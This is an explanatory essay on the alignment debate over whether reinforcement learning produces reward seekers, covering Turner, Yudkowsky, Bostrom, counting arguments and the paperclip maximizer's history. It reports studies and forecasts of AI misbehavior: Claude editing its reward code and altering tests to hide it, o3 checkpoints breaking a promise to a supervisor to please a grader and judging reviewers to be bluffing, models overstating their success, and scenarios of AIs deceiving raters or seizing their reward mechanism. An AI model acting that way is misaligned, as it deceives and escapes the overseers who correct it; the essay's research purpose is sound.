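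"Almost never" is stronger than anything in Turner's essay, and Pope applied it to training on prediction as well as on reward. It isn't clear how much Yudkowsky disagreed. In both his pseudo-humans example and the smiley faces example of 2006, the AI likes a stand-in that happens to score well. In the same interview he described the basic problem as optimizing "for one thing on the outside" and getting "a different thing on the inside". That is the weak claim, and he stated it plainly to a large general audience. But the interview came months after Turner's essay, so it can't show what he had always told people.

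Pope also explained why people like ice cream, which Yudkowsky had used as an example of evolution's failure to control what humans want. Evolution gave people reward circuits that respond to sugar, fat and salt. When someone eats ice cream, these circuits fire and make the person more inclined to eat it again. Pope's lesson for AI was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", because a learner won't acquire the taste if it never gets the reward. He admitted that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know. His account depends on the same mechanism as Turner's pizza example.

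Yudkowsky answered that the post was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. He was surprised that anyone would criticize an unscripted podcast, and suggested picking an item from his "List of Lethalities" instead. Pope replied that he had already done so seven months earlier, in a post about item 16 and its evolution analogy, which had attracted far less discussion. He pointed Yudkowsky to self-improvement, where he thought his case was strongest, and to evolution, where he most wanted an answer. Yudkowsky took up self-improvement and said Pope had misunderstood him. Pope added the correction to his post, along with his reasons for still disagreeing.

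Yudkowsky did not say in the exchange what he used to believe about reward. He did want readers to judge him by the list, where he denies in item 16 that training an AI on an objective makes it pursue that objective.

### A proponent on stage

Zack M. Davis's fictional debate *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, from October 2023, gives a version of the "we always said this" reply to a pessimist named Doomimir. He is arguing with Simplicia, an optimist who is impressed that GPT-4 can play an assistant willing to shut down when asked. Doomimir tells her that the alignment problem "was never about superintelligence failing to understand human values", because the AI will know what people want and not care.

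This "never" is about understanding, not reward, and older texts partly support it. The 2013 LessWrong essay argued that a superintelligence could know what its makers meant and still not care. A writer could have said this for decades while also expecting the AI to care only about its reward, as some commenters on that essay did.

The two characters come closer to Turner's subject when they discuss evolution. Doomimir says that humans don't represent genetic fitness as a goal, and expects AI to depart from its training objective in the same way. Simplicia agrees that trained models develop features that reduced loss during training and are not "general loss-minimizers". She doesn't mind, because nobody wanted a model that would seize control of its own input and fill it with predictable text. She calls the loss "merely a convenient chisel", echoing Turner's metaphor for reward. They disagree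 only about whether the resulting goals will be good enough.

Doomimir also warns that a powerful planner trained on human labels will learn to "hack the human labeler". Yudkowsky's list contains a similar pair of claims, that training won't instill the objective and that strongly optimizing a human signal would be fatal. The debate is good evidence that by late 2023 a careful observer could treat the weak claim as common ground between pessimists and optimists. But its characters are fictional, so it doesn't show what anyone used to believe.

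### What Pope and Chan remembered

The most detailed recollections came in response to Turner's 2024 essay, originally a memo for a retreat, which included his attack on Bostrom. Pope commented that the rationalist community around LessWrong had "completely" missed a simple interpretation of reinforcement learning. He said he had never seen it in the alignment literature before working it out himself.

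In this interpretation, rewards are weights, as in the REINFORCE formula. When the algorithm learns from several episodes at once without a baseline, an episode with a reward of 2 counts twice as much towards the update as one with a reward of 1.

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, disputed Pope's account. He wasn't part of the community between 2010 and 2015, but said that since 2016 he had heard people explain the method as giving more weight to episodes with positive reward. He remembered seeing a diagram of it in 2016 or 2017, and redrew it from memory because he couldn't find the original. He said he would be surprised if the doctoral students he knew at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI hadn't understood this, since many had taken courses on the subject and most had programmed the algorithms. He said his own teaching slides from 2022 and 2023 explained it explicitly.

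The slides are the only document in this evidence, and they date from around the time of Turner's essay or later. The rest is memory or, in the case of the students, inference, and none of it covers the years when the Singularity Institute and Bostrom published their best-known statements about reward. Still, Pope's claim was so sweeping that Chan's memories refute it if they are even roughly right. Pope also weakened his claim by adding that he had since found a "somewhat similar" description by Gwern.

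Chan then agreed that there had been "substantial confusion in this community". Some people assumed that a policy trained on an objective must choose its actions by that objective, and many confused "optimized for" with "optimal for" without noticing. Chan was defending the community's knowledge of reinforcement learning, so he had no reason to exaggerate its mistakes. If he is right, people could know that rewards are weights and explain the algorithm correctly, but still not hold the weak claim because they drew the wrong conclusion about what the algorithm produces.

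### Why people made the jump

Chan also listed the reasons he remembered hearing in 2017 and 2018 for treating trained agents as optimal ones. People at MIRI told him that they studied idealized agents because anyone who couldn't reason about them would be confused about everything else. Much of the wider community was trying to clear up philosophical confusion, often with little knowledge of machine learning. Chan thought this led many people to drift from "the thing we're studying" to "the thing we care about". Others expected optimal agents to be better models of very powerful future AI than the weak systems of the day were. He thought this argument had become steadily less convincing since GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019.

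Another reason was that the most celebrated systems of the mid-2010s, DeepMind's Atari player and its Go programs, chose actions by looking for the highest predicted score. Many people expected advanced AI to plan in the same way. Chan considered this expectation understandable but wrong in hindsight, since developers of the leading language models use variants of policy gradients. He also blamed the similarity of the words and the pioneers of reinforcement learning, who talked about their algorithms in this way.

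Texts from the time support parts of this list. In 2011 Ring and Orseau justified studying uncomputable agents by saying that such agents show the limits of computable ones, and Bostrom's example of a reinforcement learner was a backgammon program that rates positions. These reasons explain the jump, but they don't show that anyone told readers about it. A writer who meant only planners, or only ideal agents, could have said so in a sentence.

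The commenter who had defended AlphaZero as a reward maximizer made a similar historical argument from older papers. Turner had mocked the idea that researchers in the 1990s could have worked out what PPO would do to a huge language model. The commenter replied that those researchers had a broader idea of reinforcement learning. Williams's 1992 paper on REINFORCE, for example, was less about solving tasks directly than about training networks with random components for use in larger systems. The commenter couldn't think of anyone who had expected general intelligence from model-free learning alone. That makes it more plausible that people who wrote about reward maximizers were imagining planners. It doesn't establish that Bostrom or Yudkowsky were, because the papers are by AI researchers who weren't writing about catastrophe.

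Turner accepted Chan's memories as evidence but denied they showed that people "basically knew" the point. He cited Yudkowsky's old example of an economist who can do the mathematics of expected value but still buys a lottery ticket every week. He also recalled that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had said that reinforcement learning trains reward maximizers, even though Bengio could certainly explain policy gradients. Turner thought that people who had really absorbed the idea that reward shapes a network would not have been tempted to make this mistake.

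One reader asked Turner how he could tell whether people were confused or simply disagreed with him. The question was fair, because in 2022 a leading alignment researcher had discussed the imperfections of gradient descent in detail and still expected it to favor policies that choose actions for their expected reward. Chan warned of the opposite error, in which someone learns that policy gradients only reweight past behavior and concludes that they can never produce a system that plans or optimizes.

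### Irving on the debate proposal

In the 2024 essay, Turner asked how many alignment methods assume that an AI wants its training signal, and gave "AI safety via debate" as an example. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. A commenter defended the method, saying that some of its theory assumes each agent maximizes its chance of winning, but that the method makes sense without that part. The commenter hoped that Geoffrey Irving, who developed the method with colleagues, would settle the question.

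Irving's answer gave the defense little support. He said that the proposal came from modeling agents "as being optimized to increase their reward", and was an attempt to write a reward function that is harder to exploit. That wording is compatible with the weak claim. But he also said he didn't understand why Turner thought reinforcement learning was obviously not trying to increase reward. He argued that if the training algorithm tries to increase reward, and training leads agents to learn algorithms of their own, the agents will try to increase reward too.

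On rereading Turner, Irving understood that Turner meant to draw a categorical distinction between agents optimized for reward during training and agents motivated by reward. But to Irving the two cases "seem separated only by a capability gap", because a sufficiently strong agent will do better if it has learned to adapt its behavior to whatever earns reward in each new case.

Gwern's network with two levers shows that training can produce this kind of adaptation. It is less certain that training will, because an agent could instead adapt by watching for signs that it has completed the task. The two are hard to tell apart in debate, where the winner gets the reward. A debater that wants to win and one that wants reward would behave the same way unless the reward stopped matching the verdict.

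Irving's answer is unusually good testimony because he was describing the motive for his own work and passed up an easy way to avoid Turner's criticism. He could have said, as the commenter had just suggested, that he had always known trained agents wouldn't pursue reward, but he said that he expected strong ones to pursue it. His answer counts against both the claim that nobody serious held the view Turner attacked and Turner's suggestion that only confused people hold it.

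### "To stave off revisionism"

Turner expected some readers of the 2024 essay to deny that they had ever held the views he criticized. In a footnote that begins "To stave off revisionism", he wrote that people had worried that scaling up AI would lead to doom, and that they had not "always known" that the "real danger" lay in special training methods and in systems built to carry out long tasks on their own.

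The footnote is about a different belief from the one in his 2022 essay. It is attached to his claim that developers won't get a schemer just by enlarging language models, training them on text and adding a little reinforcement learning from human feedback. A schemer is what the 2019 mesa-optimization paper called a deceptively aligned system. It behaves well in training to protect some other goal, which need not involve reward.

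Turner cited no text in the footnote, so his claim rests on his recollection, which conflicts with other people's. One commenter agreed that this recipe probably wouldn't produce a schemer, but put the chance that it would at about 5 percent rather than 0.1 percent. The commenter also thought that many people who worried about deception expected developers to use long and intensive reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. Turner replied that such training could indeed be "a very bad idea".

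In a parallel discussion, Hubinger said he was most worried about deception arising after the initial training on text, and that he was "on record" as thinking it unlikely in models with no other training. This is better evidence than memory alone, because readers can check the record. But it addresses only part of Turner's charge, since the training Turner described also included some reinforcement learning.

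### What had counting arguments always meant?

Another dispute over the word "always" arose in the same weeks, and this time the claim could be checked against a text. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) disputed the argument that training will probably produce schemers because many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behavior. They argued that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of whole numbers below 10,000, and 19,999 possible sums. A network trained on 992 of these problems could in principle give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the others. Almost all of those possibilities are useless for addition, yet a real network trained on 992 examples learned to add.

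Hubinger objected that they had counted functions when they should have counted parameterizations. A function is a complete pattern of answers, while a parameterization is one setting of the network's numbers, and many settings can produce the same function. In an invented example, programs are 100 bits long. A general rule takes 20 bits and leaves 80 unused, so 2⁸⁰ programs implement it. Memorizing the training examples takes 60 bits, and the other 40 determine the answers to new questions, which allows up to 2⁴⁰ different functions with one program each. Functions that memorize therefore outnumber the general rule by about a trillion to one, but programs that implement the rule outnumber programs that memorize by the same ratio.

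Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said the counting arguments he liked "are and always have been about parameterizations". Turner didn't believe him. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger had compared three kinds of well-behaved AI to religious figures. Christ wants exactly what God wants, Luther follows the Bible's account of it, and Pascal behaves well only because he fears punishment. He said there was "essentially only one" Christ but a huge number of Pascals. Turner pointed out that this can't be a count of parameterizations, because engineers can rearrange a network's internal parts in endless ways without changing what it does.

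Hubinger answered that this was the transcript of a talk explaining the idea at a high level. He resented the "psychoanalysis" and said of his own past thoughts, "I have far more evidence about that than you do." He does, but according to a note at the top of the published transcript, he made "substantial edits" to it, so he could have fixed a loose phrase.

The published questions and answers are the best evidence. Someone asked Hubinger whether by "model space" he meant the behavior of models rather than their parameters. He replied that the two don't match exactly, because a network can implement one function in several ways, but that "it's pretty close." Most of the time, he said, he meant either the space of weights or the space of functions. This shows that he understood the distinction well before the dispute, which supports his account of what he knew. But his use of "model space"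 for both contradicts the claim of "always".

One of Hubinger's co-authors on the 2019 paper backed him up and said he didn't recall "ever thinking seriously" about counting functions. That may be true, but the paper's argument counts objectives, which are neither functions nor parameterizations. Another participant, who had repeatedly defended Hubinger's account, pointed out that people making these arguments usually talk about "bits" and "complexity", which suggests they weren't counting functions. The same participant admitted that the written versions were very hand-wavy and that people might be rationalizing after the fact.

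The talk is much clearer about reward than about counting. Hubinger said that most of the existential risk from AI came from deceptive alignment. Pascal, the deceptively aligned model in his example, can care about anything in the world and earns reward during training only to avoid punishment. So in August 2022, a month after Turner's essay, one of the most prominent arguments for catastrophe did not require an AI that wants reward for its own sake. The 2019 paper had not required one either.

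## Proponents who still expect reward seekers, and what tests show

Hubinger's 2022 case for catastrophe doesn't require an AI that wants reward for its own sake, but other researchers who warn of catastrophe kept predicting that training would produce one, and some still do. They have never accepted the strong claim, so "we always said this" is false of them if it refers to that claim. Experiments on language models have since made the disagreement more precise but haven't settled it.

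### Forecasts from 2022 to 2025

In July 2022, the same month as Turner's essay, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover". She imagined a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, with people rating the results. She assumed that companies race to build the most powerful systems, that training on human ratings can produce them, and that companies take only basic safety measures. Alex comes to understand its own training. Because raters make predictable mistakes, it gets the most reward by deceiving them whenever that raises its ratings, which Cotra called "playing the training game". If Alex seeks reward, it has a motive to seize control of whatever sets that reward once it can. Cotra also considered an Alex that plays the training game for the sake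 of some other goal, and expected that one to seize power too. Her conclusion therefore doesn't depend on Alex seeking reward, though she took reward-seeking seriously as a result of training.

In a paper published that August, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne relied much more heavily on reward. In their main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the world is going. A camera pointed at the display reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is whatever number the camera reads. Cohen and his co-authors assumed that an advanced agent would think of both hypotheses, would not strongly favour the first, and could easily test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

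Some invented numbers show how cheap the test is. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and earns 0.6 per step from honest work, or 60 in all. If the box is what counts, one step spent on the card earns nothing and leaves 99 × 0.6 = 59.4. If the camera is what counts, the card earns 1 on every step, or 100. An agent that gives the camera hypothesis a probability of p should run the test if

100p + 59.4(1 − p) > 60

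which is true once p exceeds about 1.5 percent. The paper's remaining assumptions are about whether the agent could then secure its reward against people who tried to stop it. In a later essay, Cohen put the chance of existential catastrophe above 35 percent if general AI arrives by 2070, and said he had biased his estimates towards optimism.

A commenter on that essay agreed that an advanced agent would think of the camera hypothesis, but said the question was what the agent wanted. The commenter gave the example of a monk who realizes that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but refuses to try them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen replied that an agent's deeper motives don't matter if it is trying to maximize reward, just as we don't need to know why Edward Snowden wanted to enter the White House to predict what would happen if he tried. This reply applies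 to an agent that is already trying to get reward, which the monk is not. The paper assumes that the agent pursues reward, and is about how it would plan.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), suggest how a trained system might come to pursue reward. They accept that an AI would presumably have no chance to tamper with its reward during training, but argue that it may later work out which mechanism supplied its rewards and reinterpret its past accordingly. They compare the AI to a bear cub that people train with fish. The training can fail once the cub is an adult grizzly that understands its own strength.

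The bear analogy answers one argument based on the trash robot. A system that never pressed its button in training has no habit of pressing it, but it could still decide to press it after learning what the button does. However, the analogy assumes that the system already wants reward, which is the point in dispute. A bear wants fish before anyone trains it, whereas an AI wants a number in a computer's memory only if training makes it want that.

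Steven Byrnes, who had advised Turner in 2022 to make only the weak claim, gives more specific conditions in *Reward button alignment*. He predicts that an AI that plans and learns as a human brain does would want people to press its reward button if it understood the world well, saw the button presses, experienced a few of them, and had no stronger drives. He compares the button to an addictive drug, which hooks people who try it but not people who only hear about it. A few presses would be enough, because a planner doesn't need the millions of games that AlphaZero played. Byrnes thinks that if the AI could seize the button, it would probably want to wipe out most or all humans to protect the button. A commenter doubted that the desire would last, since addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes answered that addicts have competing desires, and that he had assumed designers would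 remove such desires from the AI.

### Why language models might seek reward

These forecasts are mostly about planners or imagined future systems. In 2025 and 2026, several writers argued that language models trained with reinforcement learning could realistically become reward seekers too. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from a principle close to Turner's account of reinforcement: a pattern of thought gains influence over a system to the extent that the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen that pattern.

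Suppose a coding model's reward is the number of tests it passes, and one test in ten is wrong. A model that only wants to write correct code passes nine. Three other kinds of model pass all ten:

- a reward seeker, which wants the score
- a schemer, which wants something else in the long run, such as paperclips, and needs to keep its influence until developers put it to use
- a "kludge" of separate motives, such as satisfying the correct tests and satisfying the wrong one too

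Training on this reward can't favor any of the three, because they behave identically. The result depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. A schemer never needs to reason about its long-term goal during training, so that reasoning may disappear, leaving a reward seeker. But a vast number of different goals would make a model scheme. Kludges can act faster by skipping the reasoning, but they help less in unfamiliar tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect that training won't push even dangerous systems all the way to the best-scoring behavior, so a model with the motives its developers intended could survive despite its lower score.

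Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), also by Mallen, argues that several similar motivations are just as plausible as reward-seeking. A model might want high reward for the whole episode, high reward for its current action alone, or influence over how developers' future systems behave, even if that means less reward now. This partly supports Turner, because if the argument for reward-seeking works equally well for similar motivations, a model that cares about reward in particular is only one of several likely results. It is not very reassuring about safety, since some of these motivations are harder to detect. Mallen also thinks that a reward seeker's danger depends on how long it believes its episode is, because taking over the world to raise the score on a single short task would take too long.

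*Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which varied training can favor reasoning about reward over skills specific to each task. In that setup, the less often a model reasons about reward at the start, the more varied its training must be to favor reward-seeking. A commenter pointed out that a skill such as arithmetic also transfers well to new tasks but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favor general skills without favoring an interest in reward.

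### Cheating, tampering and Turner's reassessment

Language models often cheat on tasks, but cheating alone doesn't show that they seek reward. For example, a model may hard-code the answers that software tests check for instead of writing a program that works. Passing the tests and getting reward always go together in such a case, so a model that seeks reward, one that aims to pass the tests, and one with a habit of taking shortcuts would all do the same thing. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to separate the reward from whatever usually comes with it.

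A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Turner observed that a model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" could be speaking loosely about doing well, or imitating how AIs talk in its training texts. It could also want reward as a means to something else, or value reward for itself. Of these possibilities, his essay had argued against only the last.

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more direct test in "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024). They trained a version of Claude on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering users about politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it a new kind of task that let it edit the code that calculated its reward. Anthropic reports that the model changed its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14 percent), and that in 7 of those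 it also altered tests to hide what it had done. Turner counts 8 changes in 33,000 trials (about 0.02 percent), which seems to include only the hidden cases. A comparison model not trained on the earlier tasks never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

Either rate suggests that reward was not this model's main goal, because the model had an easy, visible way to raise it and almost never used it. The study also shows that learning milder gaming can lead a model to tamper without being trained to. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that further training against gaming and for harmlessness did not eliminate the behavior, and warns that such an artificial series of tasks may not arise naturally. The low rate is therefore weak evidence of what longer, more varied training would do to a stronger model.

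Turner relied on this study when he reassessed *Reward is not the optimization target* in December 2025. He had drafted a post admitting that widespread cheating had proved some of his predictions wrong, but then decided that the cheating was specification gaming, which the essay was not about. He stood by the essay's main claims: reward is not by definition a system's target, reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals, and reinforcement learning won't produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal.

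He withdrew his 2022 argument that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before a system knew what reward was. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that training can strengthen. He added that models may also have learned from that text that smart AIs seek reward, and then act the same way. He also now thought it would be easy to make a language model put reward first on purpose. For these reasons he became less certain of the strong claim and considered direct reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it.

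Turner also stated what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a system that, when forced to choose between doing its task and getting more reward, chooses the reward more than 70 percent of the time in varied situations. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have to cause this, without instructions or demonstrations telling the system to maximize reward. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. This last condition was not part of his 2022 definition of a reward optimizer, which depended only on the choice. A model that reliably abandoned its task whenever doing so brought more reward would meet the old definition, but might not count against the new prediction.

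### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Turner noted in 2025 that there were no good experiments on reward-seeking without tampering. Some appeared the next year, using copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. OpenAI had already found that during this kind of reinforcement learning, models began to reason more about how their tasks were graded and supervised.

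In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a user asks for one kind of number, such as an odd one, while a stray piece of data indicates that the other kind earns reward. The copy from late in training followed the hint more often than the early copy or the released o3. It even decoded the hint from an obscure programming language. It ignored the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it was responding to what the label meant. When told that people would review its reasoning if it exploited the hint, it sometimes decided that they were bluffing.

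A common early reaction to the late copy's reasoning was that the model was a reward seeker. A researcher involved in the experiment thought the correct interpretation was "we can't tell what it is". Another participant argued that only a model close to a pure reward seeker would reveal itself like this, since a schemer would want to look well-behaved. The researcher replied that nobody had yet trained the model to look well-behaved, and that a schemer might reasonably guess that developers wouldn't retrain it over such a small offense.

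Another problem is that a capable model may suspect a trick whenever its prompt mentions a grader, the program that scores answers during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy learned that the grader rewards one style of code, while OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite style. The second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, with no examples of models obeying either.

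The second party is essential. In early trials with only one, models guessed from that party's wishes what everyone else must want. A model that served its users could then look like one that served the grader. With two opposed parties, the measure of reward-seeking is a difference between two rates:

gap = (rate of a behavior when the grader wants it and leadership doesn't) − (rate when leadership wants it and the grader doesn't)

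In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and leadership that demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and leadership demands finishing the task at any cost. The early copy of o3 broke its promise 40 percent of the time with the first set and 24 percent with the second, a gap of 16 points. The late copy broke it 87 percent of the time with the first set and 9 percent with the second, a gap of 78 points.

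Højmark and colleagues found a similar but less uniform trend in coding style. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the late copy sided with the grader more than the early one did, while its choices between other authorities changed little. The rise was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. This training raised one model's average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 points, but another's only from 2 to 15. Cheating and reward-seeking can therefore go together, though they stress that neither implies the other. A model can learn to skip difficult tests without thinking about reward, and a reward seeker can behave well when good behavior is rewarded.

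These results are strong evidence that training made o3 more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted. The 9 percent figure matters as much as the 87 percent because it shows that the model usually left the task undone when it believed that leadership wanted it done and the grader wanted honesty. That resembles the choice in Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer. But an honest assistant would also keep its promise, and the documents may have primed the model to be honest, since the early copy broke fewer promises in both cases after reading them than before.

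The experiment doesn't meet Turner's 2025 conditions, because the model never tried to influence the reward signal. It also can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that pleases the grader to protect another goal. It covered only one training run on one family of models, tested mostly on short programming tasks, so it can't show how common the effect is.

Anthropic looked for related signs inside a more recent model, Claude Fable 5. According to its system card, quoted by a commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the model often registered that a grader was present without mentioning it. Usually this seemed to be a passive belief, but sometimes the model appeared to act deliberately to satisfy the grader. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model earned less reward. Most of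 the other changes were in style and presentation, and the researchers saw no dramatic increase in misbehavior. This suggests that thoughts about graders affect the model's behavior, without showing that they control all of it.

### "Reward is the optimization target"

One LessWrong critic rejects Turner's conclusion, saying that his 2022 essay covers a narrow, largely obsolete class of systems, that "for humans and LLMs, reward is the optimization target", and that this is why Claude cheats. Gwern's lever example supports part of this view, because a model-free algorithm can produce a network that itself learns to pursue reward. The o3 results support it further. But the critic's own evidence is that Claude cheats, which is equally compatible with habits. One participant asked the critic for theorems or papers and linked to the earlier debate. Another followed the link and concluded that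 reward is only sometimes the target.

Even people who accept the o3 results disagree about what they mean for everyday use. In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic distinguished "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". The critic's example was Claude Opus, which tends to make its work look more successful than it is. It readily agrees that users dislike this, but keeps doing it. A model trying to satisfy its user, or even a gullible judge of its work, ought to stop. One of the researchers behind the o3 test replied that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants. The critic had already accepted this, but thought it depended on the situation, and that much of the annoying behavior people see outside training is reflex.

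*Demand characteristics* offers a third interpretation of the same o3 copy. Psychologists use the term for cues that lead participants in an experiment to guess what the experimenter wants and act accordingly. On this account, a language model has learned about graders and evaluations from its training text. It gets more reward when it reasons about what a task is testing, so training amplifies that reasoning without any need for a misaligned goal. Turner conceded this possibility in 2025, though he would still ask whether the model had come to value the reward.

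### Who has something to concede

Cotra, Cohen and Bengio all published forecasts of reward-seeking in 2022 or later, and Christiano defended a similar expectation in his reply to Turner. They may be wrong, but they did not quietly abandon a failed prediction, a charge that also assumes the prediction has failed. Hutter moved toward the prediction. In 2012 he called such dangers "mainly open questions", and he later co-wrote one of the most detailed arguments that an advanced agent would take over its reward.

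The evidence doesn't yet show that such forecasts are wrong. The Claude model in "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" hardly ever tampered with its reward, but the late o3 checkpoint often chose what its grader favored over what its developers wanted. Both models are far weaker than the systems in the forecasts. Writers who still think reward seekers are likely have therefore conceded much less than Turner's account of the field suggests.

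Older texts such as Dewey's 2011 paper and Bostrom's book described reward as the only goal a reinforcement learner could have, and those statements would still be wrong if most powerful systems turned out to be reward seekers. Byrnes corrects this kind of language but still expects the right kind of planner to want its reward button. In *Reward button alignment* he quotes a passage in which Bostrom proposes to give an AI a chosen final goal, and says it "definitely shows its age" because people who understand inner misalignment now seldom talk that way.

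Proponents who defend the old forecast by saying that reward seekers remain likely are rejecting the strong claim, so they can't also say they always held Turner's view. At most, they could have always held the weak claim.

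## How the history has been retold: the paperclip maximizer and the 2025 book

Yudkowsky has made a "we always said this" claim about the paperclip maximizer, the best-known thought experiment in the field. In it, a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips converts the Earth and everyone on it into them. Many readers took it as a warning against giving an AI a careless instruction. Yudkowsky has since said he meant it to illustrate a failure of inner alignment, in which people aim an AI at one goal and it ends up with another. If so, he was teaching something close to the weak claim in 2003.

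### Paperclips in 2003 and 2004

The earliest known example of a paperclip maximizer is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. He described the kind of hostile AI that worried him as a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our whole human morality. He didn't explain how the AI had come to want paperclips. In the same thread, he gave AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, as an example of a hostile and extremely effective mind. AIXI-tl pursues reward by definition, so this example doesn't show what he expected training to produce.

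In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) used paperclips twice. He first argued that a superintelligence need not have human motives. Its only goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he explained that a well-meaning team of programmers might create such a superintelligence if they "make a big mistake in designing its goal system".

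Bostrom assumes throughout his paper that designers specify an AI's motivations. He recommends giving an AI an explicit top goal, because an AI that has a goal will see that changing it would make the goal less likely to be achieved. He also warns people to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it". Nobody in the paper asks for paperclips, so the mistake could in principle be of any kind, but these passages all fit an AI that has the goal its makers gave it. He was more explicit in *Superintelligence*, where the makers of a factory AI give it the goal of maximizing paperclip production.

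Bostrom's paper went online in August, five months after Yudkowsky's message, but he must have written it before the conference where he presented it. So the dates don't show who thought of the example first.

In February 2004, Yudkowsky discussed a paperclip maker with Keith Henson on another mailing list. They disagreed about whether distant parts of an AI spread across a galaxy would come into conflict as they learned different things. Yudkowsky thought the parts of a paperclip maker would not, because "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". Henson suggested that it might think about what paperclips are for, switch to plastic or to report covers, and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked why that would matter to a mind that wants only paperclips. He wrote that anyone who wants something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process".

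That advice assumes that the builders choose the goal. Yudkowsky also guessed that Henson was thinking of "some algorithm, such as reinforcement on neural nets", that doesn't cleanly separate what an AI knows from what it wants. So he already saw that a network trained by reinforcement might lack his paperclip maker's fixed target, though he didn't say what such a network would want. He used the paperclip example for systems that do separate knowledge from goals. This counts against his later account of the paperclips. It helps him slightly in the dispute with Turner, because someone who thought that reinforcement always instills the fixed goal of reward would have had less reason to distinguish the two kinds of system.

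The best early support for Yudkowsky's later account is his 2003 warning to Hibbard about tiny mannequins, which doesn't mention paperclips. In it, he described people who aim at happiness and an AI whose training gives it a standard that covers other things, including "euphoride", apparently a drug. But Hibbard proposed to wire the trained standard into the AI, so the AI would still be pursuing the goal its makers installed.

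### From paperclips to squiggles

By December 2018, Yudkowsky was correcting the usual reading of the paperclip maximizer. He wrote on Twitter that the example was about an "utter alignment failure", which leaves a superintelligence with a utility function that looks random to us. In the example, the AI happens to get the most utility per gram from "tiny molecular structures resembling a paperclip".

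Some invented numbers show why the structures are tiny. Suppose the AI assigns a value of 1 to every object of a certain bent shape, whatever its size. A steel paperclip weighs about a gram. The same shape made of 10,000 carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ grams, so a gram of carbon is enough for

1 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁹) = 5 × 10¹⁸

of them. An AI that maximizes this total would never make office supplies. The mannequins and smiley faces in Yudkowsky's quarrel with Hibbard were tiny too, and the same calculation would explain it. But the calculation works equally well whether a programmer or a training process supplied the utility function.

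Yudkowsky wrote the 2018 message about six months before the mesa-optimization paper introduced the term "inner alignment", so he hadn't simply borrowed his account from that paper. But "utter alignment failure" could describe a badly chosen goal as well as training that went wrong. He was using "inner alignment" by October 2022. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message, which he remembered as being about losing control of an AI's utility function. The March 2003 message doesn't fit that description, and nobody has found an earlier one.

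Yudkowsky's summaries from the years in between also leave out training. Econlib (2016) published a list of his main points with replies by the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky used the paperclip maximizer there to show that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it could use their atoms. Just before that, he said that intelligence can serve "a free choice of end". Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry first written for Arbital, uses the example to explain why an AI would keep its goal and seek matter and energy.

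LessWrong's volunteer-edited encyclopedia has changed its account of the paperclip maximizer several times. An older version of the entry, titled *Paperclip maximizer*, credited the idea to Bostrom and said its lesson was that a powerful optimizer could have goals completely alien to ours. The entry is now called *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* and has a historical note giving Yudkowsky's account. The edit history shows that the note first stated as fact that the intended lesson was inner alignment failure. An editor then changed this to "Yudkowsky has since stated", which is more accurate because the evidence for it is his word. The entry still recommends that programmers give an AI human values explicitly, or the ability to infer them. That advice addresses the problem of programmers choosing a bad goal rather than the problem of a goal emerging by accident in training.

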